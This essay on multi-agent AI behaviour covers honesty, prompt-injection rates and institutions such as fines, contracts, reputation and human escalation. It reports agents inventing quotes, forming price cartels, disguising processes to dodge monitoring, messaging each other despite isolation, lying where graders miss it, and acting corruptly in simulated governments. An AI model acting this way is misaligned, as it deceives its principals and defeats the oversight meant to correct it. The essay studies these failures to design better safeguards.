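Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 but easier to cheat. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs agreed that weak resistance to adversarial agents was one of Opus 4.8's problems, in a post that Backlist has archived. thezvi suspects that removing the training also made it more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. On one measure, the success rate of such attacks rose from 0.07% for Opus 4.7 to 0.26% for Opus 4.8. thezvi argues that models need to learn how dishonest people operate without copying them.

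Opus 4.8 also had problems unrelated to honesty. It often left its machine nearly empty and priced drinks well above its competitors'. At its highest reasoning setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its record of earlier events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects this made it forget things. It did much better at a lower setting, but still not as well as Opus 4.7.

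Avoiding a scam does not require an agent to lie. Suppose a supplier asks for $500 in advance for goods worth $750 to the agent, and let f be the probability that the supplier is a fraud. Paying is worthwhile when

250(1 − f) > 500f,

which means that f must be below one third. The agent can do better by estimating f more accurately, for example by checking the supplier's history or placing a small order first.

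In bargaining, however, a bluff can lower the price. Opus 4.7 invented quotes, which may explain part of its advantage over Opus 4.8. An honest agent can still ask several suppliers for real quotes, and GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without inventing any.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 also suggests that honesty and resistance to manipulation can improve together. Opus 5 resisted prompt injection better than Opus 4.8 and scored higher on various alignment tests, but it still broke truces in the Arena.

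A developer could reward profit and penalise false statements in training. If a lie saves $100 and a grader detects a quarter of such lies, the penalty must exceed $400 to make lying unprofitable on average. No penalty works against lies the grader never detects, so the agent might learn to tell only those.

Anderson predicts that training agents to resist exploitation may also make them hold on to their current goal more firmly and become less willing to accept correction from people. Anthropic's results are consistent with this, since Opus 4.8 was less likely than Opus 4.7 to ignore explicit constraints from users. But the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to what Anthropic removed from training.

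## Rules and institutions that change the setting

A company that uses someone else's model usually cannot retrain it, but it can set rules for what its agents gain, what they see, whom they can talk to and what happens when one of them breaks a rule. Social scientists call such rules institutions. Each rule can reduce one kind of failure and make another worse.

| What the deployer changes | Failure it can reduce | What it can make worse |
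|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, such as a bonus for sharing | Withholding and free-riding | Agents may do whatever earns the bonus, useful or not |
| Information about other agents | Duplicated work, misplaced trust | Rivalry, and price-matching among sellers |
| Communication channels | Miscoordination | Collusion, and the spread of harmful plans |
| Enforceable agreements | Social dilemmas | Cartels, whose members also want agreements to hold |
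| Reputation and lasting identity | Exploitation by strangers | False accusations and unfair exclusion |
| Fines and other sanctions | Grabbing and collusion | Concealment, and penalties for innocent agents |
| Access to a person who can decide | Fights over incompatible instructions | Delay, and too many questions for the person |

A shared channel helps teammates claim different tasks, but it also let the sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment form a cartel. Closing the channel did not stop them from matching prices, and it can hurt agents that need to cooperate. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated groups that shared a renewable resource. When the agents could not learn from one another and had no shared norms, the resource quickly collapsed in every environment. A deployer might do better to keep the channel open, read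 it, and let only certain agents use it to assign work.

### The same traders under five sets of rules

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how much rules matter by changing only the trading rules in a market of AI agents. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per period, so the best outcome was three trades with a total gain of 120 (70 + 45 + 5). The agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

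In a call market, everyone submits a sealed bid or asking price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gain this way. They achieved 71.5% in a continuous auction, where they arrived in turn and could accept a standing offer or post one, and about 66% when one side posted prices and the other chose among them. When the experimenter paired buyers and sellers at random for one round of bargaining, they achieved 56.4%. Random pairs made more trades than agents under posted prices, but the trades were worth less in total, presumably because the wrong buyers and sellers often met.

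The rules also determined who benefited. Buyers got 83.7% of the gain when sellers posted the prices and 14.3% when buyers did, because the side that posted prices made its offers too generous. A platform could therefore move money from one group of principals to another by choosing which side posts prices.

No rule was best for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% in the call market and 35.2% in the continuous auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 63.8% and 81.4%. The call market also leaves agents less to do, since they only have to state a price and the program finds their trading partners.

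### A fine on the test server

In the test server example, an agent that pursues only its own score does best by grabbing. Suppose the owner fines an agent 3 units each time it grabs. The table shows A's payoff.

| B's choice | A shares | A grabs, no fine | A grabs, always caught | A grabs, caught half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B shares | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| B grabs | 0 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |

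If the owner catches every grab, sharing is best for A whatever B does. If the owner catches only half, the expected fine is 1.5. That is enough to deter A when B grabs, because A would gain only 1 by grabbing, but not when B shares, because A would gain 2. Mutual sharing is therefore no longer an equilibrium. In equilibrium, either one agent grabs while the other shares, or both randomise and share half the time. Two agents that randomise still complete 2.25 units of work each on average, compared with 1 when there is no fine.

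*Institutional AI* gives the general condition that the probability of detection times the sanction must be at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. In the server example, the fine must therefore be at least 4 if detection is 50%. False alarms raise this minimum. If the detector also flags 10% of agents that shared, grabbing increases the chance of a fine by only 40 percentage points, so the fine must be at least 5. An agent that always shares then loses an average of 0.5 units per round to mistaken fines.

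B can't easily detect a grab, because it sees only that its jobs are slow. The owner can count the jobs each agent submits, unless the agent uses several accounts or disguises its jobs, as Anthropic's maths agents disguised their processes. A fine also works only if it matters to the agent. If the owner bills the company and the agent's instructions mention only finishing tests, the agent has no reason to change.

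The owner could avoid these problems by programming the queue to accept no more than half of its jobs from either agent, although A could then not use the spare capacity when B has nothing to run. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) distinguishes such rules, which make violations impossible, from rules that rely on detecting and punishing violations. A limit on requests would have protected the job queue that Anthropic's agents flooded. A technical barrier can still fail, as OpenAI discovered when agents it had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages.

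### Who does the punishing

If no owner enforces the rules, the agents can punish one another, but this creates a second dilemma. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that an agent must give something up to punish another, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour that follows. A selfish agent therefore prefers to leave the punishing to others.

Language models also seem to use punishment poorly. In an experiment with people, the option to punish raised contributions to a public good by about 12 tokens in the final round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gave agents the same option, and their final contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Some agents punished the most generous contributor at the start, before they had any history to react to. Being punished in one round had almost no effect on how much an agent punished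 in the next.

Central enforcement has worked better so far. In *Institutional AI*, two firms chose quantities of two products. Agents in this kind of market tend to collude by each taking over one product. The experiment compared firms under no rules, under a ban on collusion in their prompts, and under a program that monitored the market and imposed sanctions. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension. Each condition had 90 runs, with pairs of agents built on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

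Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the ban and 5.6% with sanctions. The ban did not reliably reduce collusion, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Under sanctions, the program issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, so the firms often broke the rules and then adjusted, and deterrence alone does not explain the drop in collusion.

The firms under sanctions also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover it. Firms with only a written ban did not get this advice, so it may explain some of the improvement. The measure of collusion is also flawed because it is based on how far each firm specialises in a product and dominates it, which is what the program watched. Firms that cut the output of both products equally would have raised prices without scoring highly for collusion. Total profits fell by 16%, but that figure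 includes the fines, so it does not show how much customers gained.

### Contracts and mediators

A contract lets the agents change the payoffs themselves. Suppose A and B agree that whoever grabs pays the other 3 units. If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing and 2 by grabbing. If B grabs, A gets 3 by sharing and 1 by grabbing, since the two payments cancel out when both grab. Sharing is better in both cases, and the money stays with the two principals.

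The contract deters even an agent that wants to maximise its lead, while a fine of 3 does not. If B shares, an agent that grabs and is fined still finishes 2 units ahead (2 to 0). Under the contract, it finishes 1 unit behind (2 to 3) because it pays the 3 units to B. The fine would have to be at least 5 to have the same effect.

A mediator achieves something similar without payments. It announces that it will share on behalf of both agents if both delegate their choice to it, and grab on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. An agent that delegates gets 3 if the other does too and at least 1 if the other does not, so it can offer to share without risking a payoff of 0.

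Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts and mediators alongside repetition and reputation. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played four social dilemmas in every combination. In the contract and mediator tests, each agent wrote a proposal, and then all the agents voted on which to use. The percentages show how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the agents achieved.

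| Rule | Share of the gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation | 23% to 32% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of these rules can, with suitable settings, support full cooperation between selfish players. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of them, so the theory does not predict how they rank. Contracts may have done well because one good proposed contract was often enough. Once the agents had accepted it, the right move was obvious.

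The gains from contracts were uneven. The version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what full cooperation would have given it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned about 56%, though that estimate is imprecise. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. A principal whose agent negotiates poorly could therefore lose money under a rule that benefits the group.

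Tewolde and colleagues warn that these rules do not distinguish cooperation from collusion. Two sellers could sign the server contract with "undercuts" in place of "grabs". A court would not enforce that version, but a smart contract might, because it is a program that makes payments automatically when its conditions are met.

### Reputation that follows an agent

Contracts require the agents to agree before they act. Reputation can work between strangers, as long as others hear how each agent behaved. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied a game in which a donor can pay c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The two then swap roles but move on to new partners, and no pair meets twice. If future donors refuse to help anyone known to have refused, a selfish agent saves c now and loses b in the next round. Helping is worthwhile when

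δb ≥ c, or equivalently δ ≥ c/b,

where δ is again the weight on the next round. If helping costs 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, δ must be at least one third.

In the experiments, recipients posted public messages about donors, with tones ranging from praise to criticism. Without these messages, agents helped between 0% and 36% of the time, depending on which of eight models they used. The messages raised that range to between 60% and 100%. When the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with the messages, as backward induction predicts.

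Public gossip can be false, so Zhu and colleagues added two agents that never helped others but praised each other and accused the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two liars, because they compared the accusations with their own experience. An agent with little experience of its own could not make that comparison, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a real system might exclude someone unfairly.

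Reputation worked much less well in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment than in Zhu and colleagues'. Tewolde and colleagues' agents saw records of past moves without any comment, and did worse when the records also covered their partners' earlier partners. Zhu and colleagues' agents received messages showing which behaviour the group disapproved of. When a 1 or 0 replaced these messages, several models cooperated less, which suggests that the comments helped. The comments may explain why the two experiments had different results, but the games and the mix of models also differed.

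Reputation deters an agent from misbehaving only if the agent cannot discard a bad one. If agents can easily register under new names and others trust newcomers, an agent can refuse to help, register again and do the same thing. Distrusting newcomers discourages this but also harms honest ones. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents choose their partners by reputation, which makes a good reputation more valuable but harder for a newcomer to earn.

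Several proposals address the problem of identity. According to *Institutional AI*, Tomašev and colleagues argued in 2025 that a safe economy of agents needs cryptographically secured identities, records of activity that nobody can alter, and smart contracts that check whether agents keep to the limits of their tasks. The market experiment in *Institutional AI* kept a permanent log of its sanctions, but it did not test whether lasting identities help, because its two firms could not change their names. Lasting identities could also help a cartel identify a member that cheated.

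### When a rule beats a stronger model

A company whose agents fail as a group can buy a better model or change how the agents work together. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compares the two options. Here, an institution is a set of rules about which agent sees what, which reports count as evidence, how the shared record changes, and how the agent that makes the final decision sees that record. Han identifies four places where a group can fail to turn what its members know into a good decision, and builds tasks for each. The table gives one example of each.

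| Where the group fails | Task | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and routing: the facts never come together | Combine 16 clues to choose among 12 answers | Divide the clues among agents and collect checked records in one table | An 8-billion-parameter model with the rule beat a 70-billion one without it by 58 points |
| Admission and dependence: bad or repeated reports count as evidence | Resist several reports that repeat one false cue | Check each report against its source | The small model with the rule beat the large one by 68 points |
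| Maintenance and incentives: the record is out of date or agents lie | Get honest reports from agents that may gain by lying | Audit 10% of reports | Accuracy rose from 26.5% to 53.5% |
| Representation and action: the decision-maker cannot use the record | Answer questions from several passages | Show a structured record in place of the passages in order | Accuracy fell by 6.7 points |

In the clue task, no agent could find the answer from its own clues. The small model, Llama 3.1 8B (2024), was right 26% of the time when three agents had two clues each. With four clues each it was right 96% of the time, and with all 16 clues divided among four agents it was always right. The larger model, Llama 3.3 70B (2024), had the same number of calls but no checked table, and better reasoning could not supply facts that never reached the shared record.

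Han also broke each rule on purpose to see whether the benefit disappeared. In one test, checking only the format of reports let a false one through, and checking reports against their sources raised accuracy by 50 points. In the simulation with dishonest reporters, sanctions of any size did not improve accuracy at all when an audit could not tell whether a report was false, which is the same detection problem the server owner had. When false reports could be identified, the 10% audit made reporters with weaker information more useful than unaudited reporters with better information.

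Stronger models sometimes didn't need the rules. In three tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no more from a working rule than from a broken one, because it could work out the same thing from the raw reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro could partly do this, while DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited greatly from the working rule. Rules for keeping a shared record up to date had only weak effects, even for some of the smaller models.

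Han designed most of the tasks around a single weakness that the rule could fix, so the large gains show the most a good rule can do. The program that checked the clues also had a record of which card each agent had seen, whereas people in a company can seldom check a colleague's report so easily. The dishonest reporters were simple simulated players. When Han replaced them with Llama and Mistral models, the models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions. However, other models lied in Vending-Bench, which suggests that this honesty would not hold under every incentive.

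### Rule-breaking in simulated governments

Rules also determine who has power over whom. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had agents play government bodies such as a treasury, a parliament or a court. They used three stylised structures, labelled communist, socialist and federal. These were not intended as models of real countries. The communist structure concentrates power in an executive and a planning authority. The socialist one has an elected government, a parliament, a constitutional court and formal roles for unions and cooperatives. The federal one separates the executive, legislature and courts, and adds independent regulators and an audit office.

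Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked the transcripts for abuses of power. A run failed if it contained at least one clear case. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of runs that failed, and the second is the percentage with core corruption, such as bribery, theft or favouritism.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5, 75 | 30, 30 | 75, 41.7 |
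| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40, 10 | 10, 0 | 80, 60 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100, 70 | 70, 50 | 90, 60 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100, 90 | 100, 80 | 90, 70 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100, 100 | 100, 80 | 100, 100 |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost every time. Structure clearly affected GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it is doubtful that it mattered more than the choice of model. Under the communist structure, switching from GPT-5 mini to Claude reduced core corruption by 65 points, more than any change of structure did for either model. GPT-5 mini had the most failures under the communist structure and Claude under the federal one. With only 8 to 12 runs per cell, smaller differences could be due to chance.

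The paper attributes the socialist structure's low rates to its distributed oversight, but the federal structure also distributes power, and Claude did worst there. The structures also differ in their economies, roles and number of agents (21, 23 and 28), any of which could explain the difference.

The paper also suggests that no structure can restrain a sufficiently capable model. It cites Qwen3.5 4B, which failed in every run, but that model is small, and the far more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed much less often. A weak model may break rules because it loses track of them. The paper also reports that light safeguards did not consistently prevent severe failures. One such safeguard was a short charter that banned bribes and collusion, much like the written ban that failed to stop the firms in *Institutional AI*.

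### A person who can settle the matter

None of these rules can settle whether a program should be in Rust or Go when two employees have asked for different languages. Some agents in Anthropic's rewriting experiment asked for a person, and a channel for such requests could have settled the matter sooner. *Governance by Design* (2026) proposes formal channels through which agents can tell the people in charge that they object to one another's plans, since those people could otherwise miss the objections. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such a channel prevents fights. Anthropic's experiment could test this if a person answered agents' requests within a few minutes in half of the episodes.

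Agents may not use a reporting channel, and people may not respond when they do. The July agents never alerted a person, and management never acted on complaints in Vending-Bench Arena. If a person intervenes, agents may start reporting rivals to gain an advantage, and the person will need evidence such as server logs to judge who is right.

The person's time is also limited. If 1,200 agents each ask one question a day and an answer takes five minutes, the company needs 100 hours of work a day to reply. Requiring agents to ask only about actions that are hard to undo would reduce that number.
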